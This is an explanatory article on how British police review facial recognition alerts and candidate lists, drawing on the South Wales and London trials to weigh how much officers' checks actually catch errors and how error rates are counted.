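# How police officers review facial recognition matches in practice

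## From a facial recognition match to a police decision

Facial recognition software measures how similar two faces are. To identify someone, police submit a picture of the person, and the software searches for similar faces among photographs of people whose names they know. Any match it suggests may be wrong, so an officer or a trained member of staff should compare the pictures before anyone acts on it.

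British police use facial recognition in three ways. Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera, often one mounted on a van, with a watchlist of photographs that officers have loaded for that deployment. After an incident, officers can use retrospective facial recognition to compare an image from CCTV, a doorbell or a phone with a large database of known faces. In operator-initiated facial recognition, an officer photographs someone they have already approached and uses a phone app to look for the person's name. The Home Office guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) gives the example of a drunk man who could not speak and carried no identification; officers used the app to find his address and took him home. South Wales and Gwent were the first forces the Home Office listed as users, and Merseyside has since put the app on 125 officers' phones in one pilot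 area, according to Liberty Investigates' *Police expand use of facial recognition apps*.

### How the software compares faces

The process is much the same in each case. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, divides it into three steps: the software finds a face in the image, turns its features into a numerical template, and compares that template with those of other faces. The picture of the unidentified person is called the probe image. The stored photograph it is compared with is called the reference image, and is very often a custody photograph from an earlier arrest. Each comparison produces a similarity score, usually a number between 0 and 1.

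A facial recognition score measures how similar two images are, so a score of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance that they show the same person. That chance also depends on how many strangers the software has compared and on whether the wanted person was there at all. For *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, Fussey and Murray (2019) watched officers at work and logged the scores of live matches. In Romford, east London, on 14 February 2019, officers stopped someone on a match that scored 0.60, and an identity check showed that they had the wrong person. About half an hour later, a match that scored 0.56 led them to someone who was on the watchlist.

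A live system scans many thousands of faces an hour, and almost none of the resulting scores are of interest to police. They therefore set a threshold that a score must reach to raise an alert, the system's notice that a passer-by may be someone on the watchlist. The Metropolitan Police used 0.55 in the London trials; POST gives 0.6 for some current systems. Raising the threshold means the system flags fewer strangers but misses more of the people police want. Reviewing alerts lets an operator dismiss false ones, where the passer-by is not the person on the watchlist, but it cannot recover matches the system missed.

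### Reviewing a live alert

When an alert comes in, the system shows the face from the camera next to the photograph from the watchlist. The operator, who is the officer or staff member watching the system, has to accept or reject the match while the person on camera is walking away. British police call this decision adjudication. Fussey and Murray describe the whole sequence as alert, adjudication, engagement, identity check and action.

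In the London trials, the operators mostly sat in a van near the cameras. They judged each match on the balance of probability, meaning whether the two images more likely than not showed the same person. If they rejected the match, the process was meant to end there. If they accepted it, they radioed a description to the intervention team on the street, who tried to find the person in the crowd. Those officers then asked for a name and, usually, an identity document. If the person offered no document, the officers could use a mobile fingerprint scanner, and anyone who refused the scan could face arrest and further checks at a police station. A passer-by whose match was wrongly accepted could therefore have to go through these checks before being cleared.

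The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), part of the official guidance for forces in England and Wales, divides the operator's job between two people. An engagement officer, who may then approach the passer-by, makes the decision with support from whoever runs the system. They should consider anything about the passer-by that could make the software less accurate (a head covering, a downward glance), the conditions (glare, rain, dim light) and the software itself.

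Until the identity check, everyone involved is only judging whether two photographs show the same person. A match that the check confirms is called a verified match. Even with a verified match, the officer still needs reasonable grounds for an arrest. POST reports 2,067 true alerts and 962 arrests for the Metropolitan Police in 2024–25. Part of the gap may arise because the watchlists include registered sex offenders whom officers stop to check that they are complying with court-imposed conditions.

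### Reviewing a retrospective search

A retrospective search starts when an investigator has footage of a crime but does not know the suspect's name. The investigator sends an image to a trained operator, often a specialist analyst, who submits it as the probe. In England and Wales the usual database is the Police National Database, which holds more than 16.5 million facial records. The software returns a ranked list of the most similar faces, called a candidate list, and the analyst picks one or none. According to the Home Office factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), the analyst should then pass a confirmed match to an investigating officer, who should look at it again and weigh it with all the other available evidence.

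At that stage the match is intelligence, a lead to follow up. Before making an arrest, the investigator should look for corroboration, meaning evidence independent of the facial match that links the person to the offence, such as a fingerprint or phone records that place the suspect nearby. A second officer's agreement that the two photographs look alike is not corroboration, because the software has already searched millions of faces for the ones that most resemble the probe image. The people on the list will therefore tend to look like the suspect whether or not the suspect is among them. The National Physical Laboratory, a British measurement institute, found in tests that at police settings the database search returned the right person 99% of the time when that person was in the database. When the person is not in the database, every face on the list belongs to someone else, and the correct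 decision is to reject them all.

Analysts who review a candidate list don't have a crowd moving past them, which should make the comparison easier, but they also can't question the person. An operator who wrongly accepts a live alert will often find out within minutes, when the person produces a driving licence. If an analyst picks the wrong candidate, that person's name goes into the investigation and can stay there until somebody looks for evidence that would contradict the match.

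Most searches produce no match or lead. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 81 matches or leads from 4,006 searches, about 2%, across the Police National Database and a separate database of child abuse images. These figures don't show how many of the other searches returned the right face but the analyst did not select it.

### Measuring what review does

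The share of alerts that operators accept is the easiest measure to collect, but on its own it shows little about their skill, since an operator who decides at random and one who studies every face may both accept half. A better test compares the share of all matches that are correct before review with the share of accepted matches that are correct. If review works, the second share should be clearly higher.

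Operators can also wrongly dismiss a correct match. These wrongful rejections almost never come to light, because nobody checks the identity of someone who isn't stopped. For this reason, Fussey and Murray did not treat rejected alerts as software errors, and counted a match as correct or incorrect only after an identity check. They did see one wrongful rejection exposed by accident. The operators in the van at Romford had rejected the 0.56 match, but officers on the street, who had received the same alert on a handheld device, stopped the person anyway.

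Official definitions count an operator's wrongful rejection of a correct match as a software error. Under the College of Policing terminology, an alert becomes a "false alert" when the operator judges it to be one, without anybody speaking to the person; a "confirmed false alert" requires an actual encounter. The academic evaluation of the early South Wales trials also relied on the operator's judgement. Police can measure how often the software misses people by putting photographs of their own staff on a test watchlist and sending them past the cameras, but this doesn't test the operator's decisions.

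The choice of denominator causes more public argument than any of this. The College defines the false alert rate as false alerts divided by everyone who passes the camera, while critics divide by the number of alerts. In 2018 the campaign group Big Brother Watch said that 98% of police matches nationally had been wrong. Evaluators of the technology replied that the proper comparison was with the number of faces scanned, which gives a far lower figure. In POST's figures for London in 2024–25, 10 of 2,077 alerts were false, which is about 0.5% of alerts but 0.0003% of faces scanned, a more than thousandfold difference due entirely to the denominator.

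The dispute over how to calculate error rates continues. Western Australia Police reported nine incorrect alerts from 1.38 million scanned faces in a recent trial, and a civil liberties group objected to how they calculated the error rate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). London's Metropolitan Police reported one false alert from almost half a million faces in a Croydon pilot, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. The rate per face is relevant to a passer-by who wonders how likely the camera is to flag them by mistake, but an operator deciding whether to send officers after somebody needs the rate per alert.

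An invented example shows how the measures are related. Suppose that 100,000 people walk past a camera and 10 of them are on the watchlist. The system finds 8 of the 10 and also raises 10 false alerts. Only 8 of the 18 alerts are right (44%), even though the system raises a false alert for only about one face in 10,000. An operator then rejects 60% of the false alerts and 10% of the true ones. The fractions in the table are averages over many such days, and for simplicity the example assumes that the intervention team finds everyone it looks for.

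| | Right person | Wrong person | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts before review | 8 | 10 | 44% |
| Alerts the operator rejects | 0.8 | 6 | 12% |
| Stops after review | 7.2 | 4 | 64% |

The operator spared six people a pointless stop and let slightly less than one wanted person go. This is useful, but more than a third of the stops are still of the wrong person. The operator accepted 62% of the alerts. Accepting 62% at random would have led to about 5 correct stops and 6 wrong ones, and the share of correct stops would have stayed at 44%.

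The share of stops that are correct also depends heavily on how many people in the crowd are on the watchlist. If only one such person walks by instead of ten, with the same software and operator, about 7% of alerts are right before review and 15% after it. Most of the stops are now mistakes, even though the operator is as good as before. So a low share of correct stops does not by itself prove careless review, and a high share may be due more to good software, or to a crowd with many wanted people in it, than to the operator.

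Police records of the first version of the day would also slightly overstate the number of false alerts. Under the College's definitions, the force would log 10.8 false alerts (6.8 that the operator rejected and 4 that identity checks disproved), although the software had raised only 10. The records overcount because they include every true match that the operator rejects.

### Safeguard or formality

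The Home Office regards human review as an effective safeguard. Its guide says that a trained officer always checks what the system has found, and that this makes it "far less likely that the police will arrest the wrong person", but it gives no figure for how many errors officers catch. British data protection law also relies on human involvement, since it generally forbids significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises another statute with its own safeguards.

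Others suspect that the check is often a formality. The usual explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with too little scrutiny. In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported on retrospective searches. According to Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian's coverage, inspectors found that some investigators did not know a match was intelligence rather than evidence, and that some acted on possible matches without enough corroboration. Fussey, a former police adviser on the technology, said the report gave examples of investigators taking the computer's suggestions at face value. These findings show that the check can fail, but the inspectors described excessive reliance on the results in only a small number of cases, which is not enough to conclude that it usually fails.

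Both sides may be right about different cases. An analyst with a sharp photograph, plenty of time and no stake in the outcome has a different job from an operator in a van whose colleague has already set off after the suspect. If such conditions affect the review, the way a force arranges the task could matter as much as the decision to have a human check at all. That includes how long the reviewer has, how good the image is, how many similar faces the software offers, and whether anyone on the street is waiting for the answer.

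## South Wales, 2017–2018: the first live deployments

South Wales Police ran their first large deployment of live facial recognition from 31 May to 3 June 2017, when Cardiff hosted the Champions League football final. Over the next ten months they took their camera vans to rugby internationals, concerts, a boxing match and an Elvis festival. Ed Bridges, a former Cardiff councillor, later challenged some of the force's deployments in court.

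The Home Office helped pay for the system on condition that the force commission an independent evaluation from Cardiff University. That evaluation, *An Evaluation of South Wales Police's Use of Automated Facial Recognition* (Davies, Innes and Dawson, 2018), followed the project until March 2018. In *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, a later article comparing South Wales with London, Fussey, Davies and Innes disclose that the study's funding came through South Wales Police. The force was in effect paying for a study of its own system, though the evaluators published a good deal that reflected badly on it.

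Six researchers spent about 20 hours with operators during the Champions League week, and one researcher spent another 17 hours at later events. The team compared the system's automatic record of alerts with the logbooks in which operators had to record each decision. After the final, 31 operators also filled in a questionnaire. All of them said they would feel confident using the system again, though this doesn't show that they used it well. Most had no experience of CCTV or surveillance work. Before the final, they had about three hours of training from an engineer at NEC, the Japanese company that supplied the software, and a briefing from the force on procedure. There was no formal training after the final, and new operators learned the job from a colleague who had done it before.

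### Inside the vans

Each van usually had two operators. When an alert sounded, they compared the two faces, sometimes opening a wider view of the scene, and then looked outside for the person. Often one searched the crowd while the other read out a description. They told the researchers that they compared eyes, noses, mouths, jawlines and hairlines. They also liked to know what offence the person on the watchlist was wanted for, although this has no bearing on whether two faces match. Matches did not always get a second opinion, because in some vans one operator made most of the decisions, and civilian staff tended to leave decisions to police officers.

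Even when operators accepted an alert, officers did not always stop anyone. Intervention teams were often away on other jobs, and sometimes the operators didn't know where they were. At the boxing match, one operator wanted officers to check a woman's identity but had no team to send. The cameras were zoomed in on faces, which helped the software but left operators with little else to describe. Clothing may not help at a rugby match anyway, where much of the crowd may be wearing the same red shirt. Fussey and colleagues describe a suspect who disappeared from Cardiff's main shopping street surprisingly fast, on a bicycle that was outside the picture. NEC was supposed to provide a phone app that would show alerts to officers on the street, but the app kept losing its connection and the force never adopted it.

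Alerts could also arrive late. On the first day of the Champions League deployment, a researcher noted a 90-second gap between the camera's timestamp and the alert. Someone walking at an ordinary pace covers more than 100 metres in that time, and one operator said the delay made the tool "operationally useless". A second researcher saw repeated delays of only a second or two, so 90 seconds was probably the extreme. Dense crowds remained a problem even after NEC replaced its algorithm. As spectators left the Wales–Scotland rugby match in February 2018, the software stopped detecting faces for 15 to 20 minutes, leaving operators with nothing to review.

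### The Champions League final

The system raised 2,632 alerts over the four days. Operators judged 78 (3%) to be true, rejected about 1,900 and left about 640 without a recorded decision. Police made one arrest. The stream of poor matches left operators bored and frustrated.

Excluding a test list of police staff, 15 people on the watchlists accounted for more than a quarter of all alerts. For 13 of them, the police had used photographs not taken in a custody suite, and many of the 15 were squinting, smiling or holding their heads at an angle. The force used better photographs at later events, but some still produced repeated false matches. At the boxing match, one woman's rather old photograph was falsely matched with nine different people. Another woman's photograph produced 10 false alerts across the autumn and spring rugby matches, although the evaluators could see little wrong with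 it. They suspected that she was a "lamb", the specialist term for someone whose type of face attracts false matches. Operators can learn to dismiss a photograph that keeps coming up, but they might then also dismiss a correct match.

The 78 "true positives" in the evaluation by Davies and colleagues are alerts that operators believed were correct, including any that officers found to be wrong after stopping the person. The 3% is therefore the operators' acceptance rate, and the share of alerts that were correct could be higher or lower.

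In May 2018 the force's own figures for the same event were 2,470 alerts, of which 2,297 were wrong, according to the BBC's *2,000 wrongly matched with possible criminals at Champions League*. That leaves 173 correct alerts, compared with the evaluators' 78. Peskett (2025), in *Has using facial recognition to combat crime in south Wales*, gives newer police data in which the total has risen to 2,632 but the number of correct alerts is still 173. The newer data also include 2,554 incorrect alerts, which with the 173 correct ones would make a total of 2,727. Fussey and colleagues attribute "slight differences" between the evaluators' figures and the force's to poor data in the logbooks, but the force's count of correct alerts is more than twice the evaluators'.

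### Fewer alerts, and more that operators believed

Results looked much better by the following spring. The table shows the main events, with the force's threshold for each. The Champions League figures for rejected and unclear alerts are the evaluators' totals minus the figures for the other events.

| Event | Algorithm | Threshold | Alerts | Judged true | Judged false | No clear decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
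| Champions League, May–June 2017 | Old | 0.55 | 2,632 | 78 | 1,916 | 638 |
| Elvis festival, September 2017 | Old | 0.60 | 18 | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| Boxing match, October 2017 | Mostly old | 0.57 | 60 | 5 | 39 | 16 |
| Autumn rugby, November–December 2017 | New | 0.57 | 91 | 13 | 48 | 30 |
| Six Nations rugby, February–March 2018 | New | 0.59 | 48 | 22 | 22 | 4 |

The evaluators counted 2,710 alerts from the old algorithm, including those from the boxing match. Operators judged 94 of these true and 1,962 false, and 654 were unknown. The new algorithm produced 146 alerts, including 7 from a Kasabian concert. Operators judged 38 true and 72 false, and 36 were unknown. Excluding the unknowns, operators judged about 5% of the old algorithm's alerts true and about 35% of the new one's.

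Davies and colleagues credit the new algorithm and the operators' growing familiarity with the system's settings. They had some direct evidence that the algorithm helped. At the boxing match, one laptop ran it on the same camera feeds as the old algorithm, and several times it raised alerts that the old algorithm did not. It also kept finding faces for longer as the light faded.

A slightly higher threshold would have removed over 60% of the Champions League alerts before any operator saw them, because more than 1,600 scored 0.57 or less. For the final, the force collected photographs from British, Spanish, Italian and other European police, and some came from social media or surveillance. Afterwards it used only good custody photographs.

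The effects of each change are hard to separate because the force made several at once and the events were so different. The old algorithm produced 18 alerts at the Elvis festival, and operators believed 11 of them. In a police operation in central Cardiff that October, it produced 20, and operators believed 9, according to Fussey and colleagues. Both deployments were much smaller than the one at the Champions League final, and the October operation targeted people wanted on warrants, so a larger share of the people passing the cameras may have been on the watchlist.

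The most puzzling change came between the autumn and spring rugby, when the share of alerts that operators believed rose from 14% to 46% even though the algorithm was the same. The force had raised the threshold from 0.57 to 0.59, but half of the autumn alerts with a recorded decision had scored exactly 0.59 and would still have got through. Better record-keeping explains some of the change, since a third of the autumn alerts had no clear decision. Operators may also have come to trust the system more. The researchers saw operators' confidence grow as the software improved, and an operator who trusts the system more will accept more alerts whether or not they are correct.

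### What happened after operators said yes

The Six Nations rugby matches provide a partial check. For these games, the force switched from ordinary logbooks to ones designed for facial recognition, and operators began to note what happened after they accepted an alert. Of the 22 alerts they judged true, 5 led to a stop, a confirmed identity and an arrest. Another 7 led to stops of people who were not on the watchlist. The evaluators list 8 more as unclear and 1 as having no outcome.

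Those figures add up to 21. The 8 unclear cases are also given as 41% of the total, which would be 9 out of 22, so one number is probably wrong. One table also gives 2 arrests for the Six Nations instead of 5. The 5 is more likely to be right because it fits the evaluators' total of 14 arrests under the new algorithm.

The operators were right in 5 of the 12 cases with a clear outcome, or 42%. If they were also right in all ten of the unclear cases, the figure would rise to 15 of 22 (68%), and if they were wrong in all ten, it would fall to 5 of 22 (23%).

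Operators also rejected 22 alerts at the Six Nations. If every rejection was right, and the 12 known outcomes are typical, their review raised the share of correct matches from about 21% to 42%. Any wrongful rejections would make the gain smaller. Operators were probably not choosing at random, because they were more likely to accept alerts with higher scores.

South Wales Police's *Freedom of Information Request 584/18* (2018) lists 7 interventions, or stops, at the Italy match and 6 at the France match. Operators logged only 12 clear outcomes across all three matches, so at least one of these 13 stops has no clear result in the logbooks.

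Big Brother Watch's *The Lawless Growth of Facial Recognition in UK policing* (2018) gives police figures for all deployments up to 11 March 2018. The force counted 234 correct alerts, 110 interventions and 15 arrests, and officers had stopped 31 people the system had wrongly matched. The force's project lead explained that some alerts may have been "for intelligence only", meaning the police wanted to know the person was there but did not plan to stop them.

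The Champions League accounts for most of the stops in these figures. According to Peskett, the force recorded 96 interventions on correct alerts there and 5 on incorrect ones, even though its chief constable had said that officers "did not take action". That leaves 26 wrong stops at the other events. The total of 110 interventions presumably covers only correct alerts, because subtracting the 101 Champions League stops would leave 9, too few to include those 26. On that reading, officers at the other events made 14 correct stops and 26 wrong ones, so about a third were correct, not far from the Six Nations result. The Champions League count is doubtful, because the police claim 96 stops on correct alerts but the evaluators found that operators had accepted only 78 alerts in total.

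The consequences seem to have been mild for most people stopped by mistake. Officers explained what had happened and invited them into the van to see the two pictures, and some agreed that there was a resemblance. But operators told the researchers about a woman in her early twenties who was upset that officers had taken her for someone of about 50. They also described a man who came back to the van later, worried that he would keep being stopped.

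### Errors caught and people found

Operators stopped most false alerts from leading to an intervention. Under the old algorithm they rejected nearly 2,000 alerts, and even if some of those were correct, sending officers after all of them would have meant many pointless stops. Police figures for the whole of 2018 show that 21 of 88 incorrect alerts led to an intervention, so about three-quarters went no further. In 2019, 21 of 59 did, so a little under two-thirds went no further. South Wales Police said in August 2018 that they had not arrested anyone on a false alert and had received no complaints from the public, and they credited human judgement for this.

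Many of the early rejections were probably easy, because with the threshold at 0.55 the system put forward large numbers of weak matches. Operators told the researchers that after the changes they could see clear similarities between the faces, which makes a false alert harder to spot. That may be why they rejected some 1,900 alerts at the Champions League but still sent officers to the wrong person at least seven times during the Six Nations.

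The system also led police to people they were looking for. Davies and colleagues count 18 arrests from live deployments. One was of a man suspected of a violent offence at a nightclub in late 2017. The force's retrospective unit had picked him out from CCTV, and a warrant followed. The live system raised an alert when he walked past a camera in central Cardiff in February 2018. At the Kasabian concert in December, officers ordered two suspects to leave and arrested a man who was wearing a woman's swimsuit under his clothes, a method pickpockets use to hide stolen phones. By the next day nobody had reported a phone lost or stolen, compared with more than 20 reports at previous concerts. A single concert is weak evidence that the system prevented theft, but the evaluators concluded that police had found people they would not otherwise have identified. They suggested calling the technology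 "assisted" facial recognition, because a person had made the decision in every case.

The records cannot show how many wanted people the operators let past. Some operators wrote full notes on how they reached a decision, while others left out the decision or logged nothing. About a quarter of alerts have no clear decision under either algorithm, and nobody knows whether those were obvious mistakes that a busy operator skipped or matches that deserved a closer look. The evaluation's headline figure of 2,755 "false positives" includes roughly 700 alerts that no operator had clearly judged to be false.

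The gaps also spoiled the force's attempt to use the test list of police staff to measure how often the system missed people. At the Champions League, that list produced 367 alerts, but operators recorded no decision for 157, and record-keeping for the list got worse at later events. The evaluators instead ran their own small trial. Seven volunteers whose pictures were on the watchlist walked past the cameras more than 90 times in total, and the system matched them on about 76% of the walks. Cardiff University's *Evaluating the Use of Automated Facial Recognition Technology in Major Policing Operations* (2018), the press announcement of the study, presents this as the system correctly identifying "a person of interest" around 76% of the time. The volunteers were researchers, most with good photographs, and the trial tested only the software.

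## London, 2018–2019: what happened to 42 alerts

Logbook entries in South Wales often ended with the operator's decision, so nobody can say how many accepted alerts were correct. The London record is fuller because Pete Fussey, a sociologist from the University of Essex, watched the last six of the Metropolitan Police's ten trial deployments. Those six took place at Stratford, Soho and Romford between June 2018 and February 2019. For each alert, Fussey and Daragh Murray report what the officers decided and, if they stopped someone, what the identity check showed. Murray led the legal half of the work, in which they concluded that a court might well find the trials unlawful.

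The researchers did most of their observation in the control room, which was a van everywhere except Stratford. They also went to briefings, debriefings and planning meetings, and talked to the officers on the street. The force gave them documents and refused no interview requests. The researchers checked every stop with the force's evaluation team and mostly followed its rules for counting alerts. The two sides therefore agreed on the figures, and their later argument was about what the figures meant.

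The University of Essex's *New report raises concerns over Met Police trials of live facial recognition* (2019) describes the study as the first independently funded academic report on a British force's use of the technology. The Economic and Social Research Council, a public research funder, paid for it, although Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, wrote that the Metropolitan Police had commissioned it. The force saw a draft and chose not to use its right of reply.

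The six deployments produced fewer than a third of the 150 alerts in the London trials. The four earlier deployments produced 104, including 96 at the 2017 Notting Hill Carnival, where the force was still using an older algorithm.

### From 46 alerts to 22 stops

The software raised 46 alerts while the researchers were watching. They excluded three that came before the intervention team was in place, and a fourth that came when someone officers had already checked walked past the cameras again about an hour later. The later article by Fussey, Davies and Innes counts this repeat alert differently, so totals in other accounts may differ by one. The remaining 42 alerts break down as follows.

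| Deployment | Watchlist | Alerts analysed | Rejected | Lost in the crowd | Stopped: wrong person | Stopped: right person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford, 28 June 2018 | 489 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Stratford, 26 July 2018 | 306 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Soho, 17 December 2018 | 2,226 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Soho, 18 December 2018 | 2,226 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Romford, 31 January 2019 | 2,401 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
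| Romford, 14 February 2019 | 1,996 | 15 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | | 42 | 16 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

At Stratford, officers accepted every alert, and all of the matches were wrong. Other officers had questioned one of the men a few minutes before he was stopped because of how he reacted to a nearby knife detector, and had decided he had done nothing wrong. He then had to prove who he was to the officers who stopped him. On the second day, the system raised one alert in ten hours. Officers lost the person in the crowd, found them again on the shopping centre's security cameras, and learned that the match was wrong.

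Officers accepted the first seven alerts, only one of which was correct. They first rejected an alert at 13:28 on 17 December, about halfway through the third deployment, when the software matched a passer-by with a photograph of a much older woman. Including that one, they rejected 16 of the remaining 35. Some of the rejections must have been easy, because in two cases the passer-by and the person on the watchlist were of different sexes, and in another they were of different ethnicities.

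Four people got away after officers had decided to stop them. In Leicester Square, a week before Christmas, the camera had captured only a man's face, so the operators had to describe him to colleagues in the packed square as blond and in his twenties. At Romford, on the coldest day of the winter, they described a person in a black coat with a fur hood. The operators later concluded that this person and the woman they lost at the second Romford deployment were probably not on the watchlist.

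The tables for Soho and Romford list eight arrests after alerts, the same as the number of correct matches, but these were not the same eight people. One correctly matched person was no longer wanted, and officers let them go. Officers in Soho arrested a person stopped on a wrong match after a fingerprint scan showed that they were wanted for something else. Another person, correctly matched in Soho, said that the courts had already dealt with the offence on the watchlist. Police records showed that they were wanted for a lesser offence, malicious communications, and officers arrested them for that.

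Two of the eight correct matches came from out-of-date watchlist entries. Staff had to assemble each entry by hand from several police databases, which were updated at different speeds, and an operator comparing two faces cannot tell that a case is closed. Only six of the 42 alerts, or 14%, led officers to the right person who was also still wanted for the listed offence.

### How much the officers' review helped

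Officers confirmed 8 alerts as correct, which is 19% of the 42 alerts and 36% of the 22 stops they made. The higher rate among stops doesn't establish that review helped, because nobody checked the identities of the 16 people whose matches officers rejected.

In the best case, where all 16 rejections were right, the software raised at least 30 false alerts. Officers caught 16 of these and acted on 14, so review removed at most 53% of the false alerts. If the four people lost in the crowd were also wrong matches, the figure falls to 47%.

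Even a few wrongful rejections would reduce the benefit of review. If every rejection was right, 8 of the 38 alerts (21%) were correct before review, leaving aside the four people who got away, compared with 8 of the 22 stops (36%) after it. But if six of the 16 rejected people were really on the watchlist, 14 of the 38 alerts (37%) were correct before review, and officers would have done as well by picking 22 of them at random. Six is probably too many, given how obvious some of the mismatches were, but two or three would not be surprising.

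Fussey and Murray call the human judgement of matches "extremely unreliable" because officers thought 26 alerts credible enough to act on and only eight proved correct. That is a little harsh, since four of the 26 were never resolved, and a low share of correct stops can also mean that few wanted people walked past the cameras. A fairer test is the standard officers were given, the balance of probability, which means each match they accepted should have been more likely right than wrong. On average, at least 11 of the 22 stops should then have been correct. But 22 coin tosses produce eight heads or fewer about one time in seven, so the shortfall could be chance. It is also unfair to blame the operators for every wrong stop, because some stops happened before they had finished deciding.

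The similarity scores tell more. The study gives them for the 37 alerts at Soho and Romford, where the threshold was 0.55:

| Score | Alerts | Rejected | Lost in the crowd | Stopped: wrong person | Stopped: right person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 to 0.60 | 30 | 15 | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| 0.61 and above | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

When the score was above 0.60, officers stopped the right person every time. At 0.60 and below, they accepted half the alerts. Review made the most difference in this group, which had 15 of the 16 rejections, but 9 of the 11 stops were still of the wrong person.

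At these two places, a slightly stricter threshold of 0.61 would have prevented all nine wrong stops that remained after officers' review, without any human judgement, but it would also have prevented two correct ones. Nobody knew this at the time, and a threshold chosen after seeing the results will look better on those results than on new alerts. The figure also doesn't apply to the software forces use now, which scores matches on a different scale.

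At Romford, 6 of 13 stops were correct, compared with 2 of 9 at Stratford and Soho. Fussey and Murray saw operators grow more confident in using their discretion as the trials went on. But the force had also bought better cameras after Soho, and four of the six correct Romford matches scored 0.61 to 0.69 and another 0.83, so the officers there had clearer matches to judge. Officers rejected 8 of 23 alerts at Romford, a smaller share than the 8 of 14 they rejected at Soho.

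### The handheld devices at Romford

The rejection rate was lower at Romford partly because the control room no longer made the final decision. The force had given tablets to the intervention teams at Stratford and Soho, but these kept failing and officers hardly used them. For Romford, it replaced them with smartphone-sized devices that worked well enough for officers to rely on.

The devices were meant to let officers see the face they were looking for, since a radio description such as "black coat, fur hood" is not much help in a crowd. They were also meant to add another check, because an officer near the person could compare the photograph with the real face and call off the stop if the control room had made a mistake.

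But the alert reached the handheld devices and the control room at the same time, so officers on the street did not have to wait for the operators' opinion. The main system showed operators only matches that scored at least 0.55. The officers' devices had no threshold and listed the highest-scoring possible match first, with weaker ones underneath, including some below 0.55.

Adding a second reviewer can reduce or increase mistaken stops, depending on whether both officers must agree. If two officers each wrongly accept 40% of false alerts and judge independently, 16% of false alerts lead to a stop when both must agree, and 64% do when either can act alone. Letting either officer act alone also finds more wanted people. If each officer accepts 90% of correct alerts, 99% of correct alerts lead to a stop, compared with 81% when both must agree. Real officers looking at the same two pictures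 will tend to make the same mistakes, so the differences would be smaller in practice, but in the same direction.

The force meant to have the first arrangement and got something close to the second. Street officers never called off a stop that the control room had ordered. At the second Romford deployment, on 14 February 2019, they made the decisive choice to stop someone at least five times:

| Time | Score | Control room's position | Result |
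|---|---|---|---|
| 15:28 | 0.60 | Busy with the previous alert | Wrong person |
| 16:00 | 0.56 | Rejected the match | Right person, arrested |
| 16:16 | 0.61 | Still deciding | Right person, arrested |
| 16:31 | 0.56 | Rejected the match after the stop | Wrong person |
| 17:12 | 0.57 | Rejected the match | Wrong person |

The study is inconsistent about the three wrong stops. One passage says the control room had already discarded all three matches. But the notes on the 15:28 alert say the operators had no capacity to deal with it, and the account of the 16:31 stop says they rejected the match only afterwards. The table follows the more detailed descriptions where they exist.

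In the 16:31 stop, five plain-clothes officers surrounded a 14-year-old boy in school uniform about 20 metres from the van and led him by the wrists into a side street. One of the researchers was standing close by and later reviewed video of the stop. The report describes the boy as visibly distressed and clearly intimidated. An identity check showed that he was not the person on the watchlist. A woman then began shouting at the officers about how they were treating children. Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, spoke to the boy's mother and said he had come away with a "completely negative view of the police".

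In this case the operators' judgement was correct but came too late to matter. Senior officers said afterwards that they needed to change how their teams approached people. More than one also said that, in police culture, it is not easy for senior ranks to tell uniformed officers how to behave on the street.

Making everyone wait for the control room would have prevented three wrong stops, including the boy's, but it would also have let at least one wanted person go, and perhaps two, depending on what the operators decided about the 16:16 alert. This doesn't show that the force should have made everyone wait. Without the five street decisions, officers would have made 17 stops across the six deployments, 6 of them correct. That is 35%, almost the same as the actual 36%, so the devices led to more correct and more wrong stops in about the same proportion.

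The 16:00 arrest is also rare evidence of how often operators reject correct matches. By the study's broader account, street officers acted on four matches that the control room had rejected, and one of the four was correct. If the other 16 rejections were wrong at the same rate, four more wanted people walked away, and review as a whole achieved very little. Four cases are far too few to establish the rate, and street officers presumably acted on the rejected matches that looked most convincing to them, so the true rate is probably lower. Police nearly missed another wanted person in Soho, where an operator was concluding that the match was wrong while a colleague who had already left the van was stopping the person.

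The count of 22 stops leaves out some people whom the trials affected. At the first Romford deployment, an officer with a handheld device photographed someone who seemed to be avoiding the cameras, and the encounter ended in an arrest. The study does not count this encounter because the main system had raised no alert, and it also leaves out any matches that came only from the handheld devices. That day, police arrested so many people who would not walk past the cameras that the force ran short of officers and ended the deployment early, at about 4:30 p.m.

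### How the force counted its errors

When the Essex report came out in July 2019, the Metropolitan Police said their own analysis gave an error rate of 0.1%. Duncan Ball, a deputy assistant commissioner, said the force was "extremely disappointed", according to The Canary's *The Met's dangerous experimentation with facial recognition technology is causing significant concerns* (2019), which drew on Sky News. Thompson told readers that the system was 81% inaccurate. Both figures come from the same trials, and there are at least two other ways to calculate the error rate.

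| What counts as an error | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| A false alert, out of all faces scanned | About 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| An alert that officers rejected, out of all alerts | 16 of 42 | 38% |
| A stop of the wrong person, out of all stops | 14 of 22 | 64% |
| An alert not confirmed as correct, out of all alerts | 34 of 42 | 81% |

Fussey and Murray got the 38% figure by applying the definition from the South Wales evaluation. Under that definition, all 14 wrong stops, including the schoolboy's, count as successes for the software because an officer believed the match.

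The 81% figure errs in the other direction because it counts the 16 rejected matches and the four people lost in the crowd as mistakes, despite the study's own warning against doing so. Identity checks showed that at least 14 of the 42 alerts were wrong, so the real error rate was between 33% and 81%. It was probably nearer the top, because the unchecked matches nearly all had low scores and several were plainly wrong.

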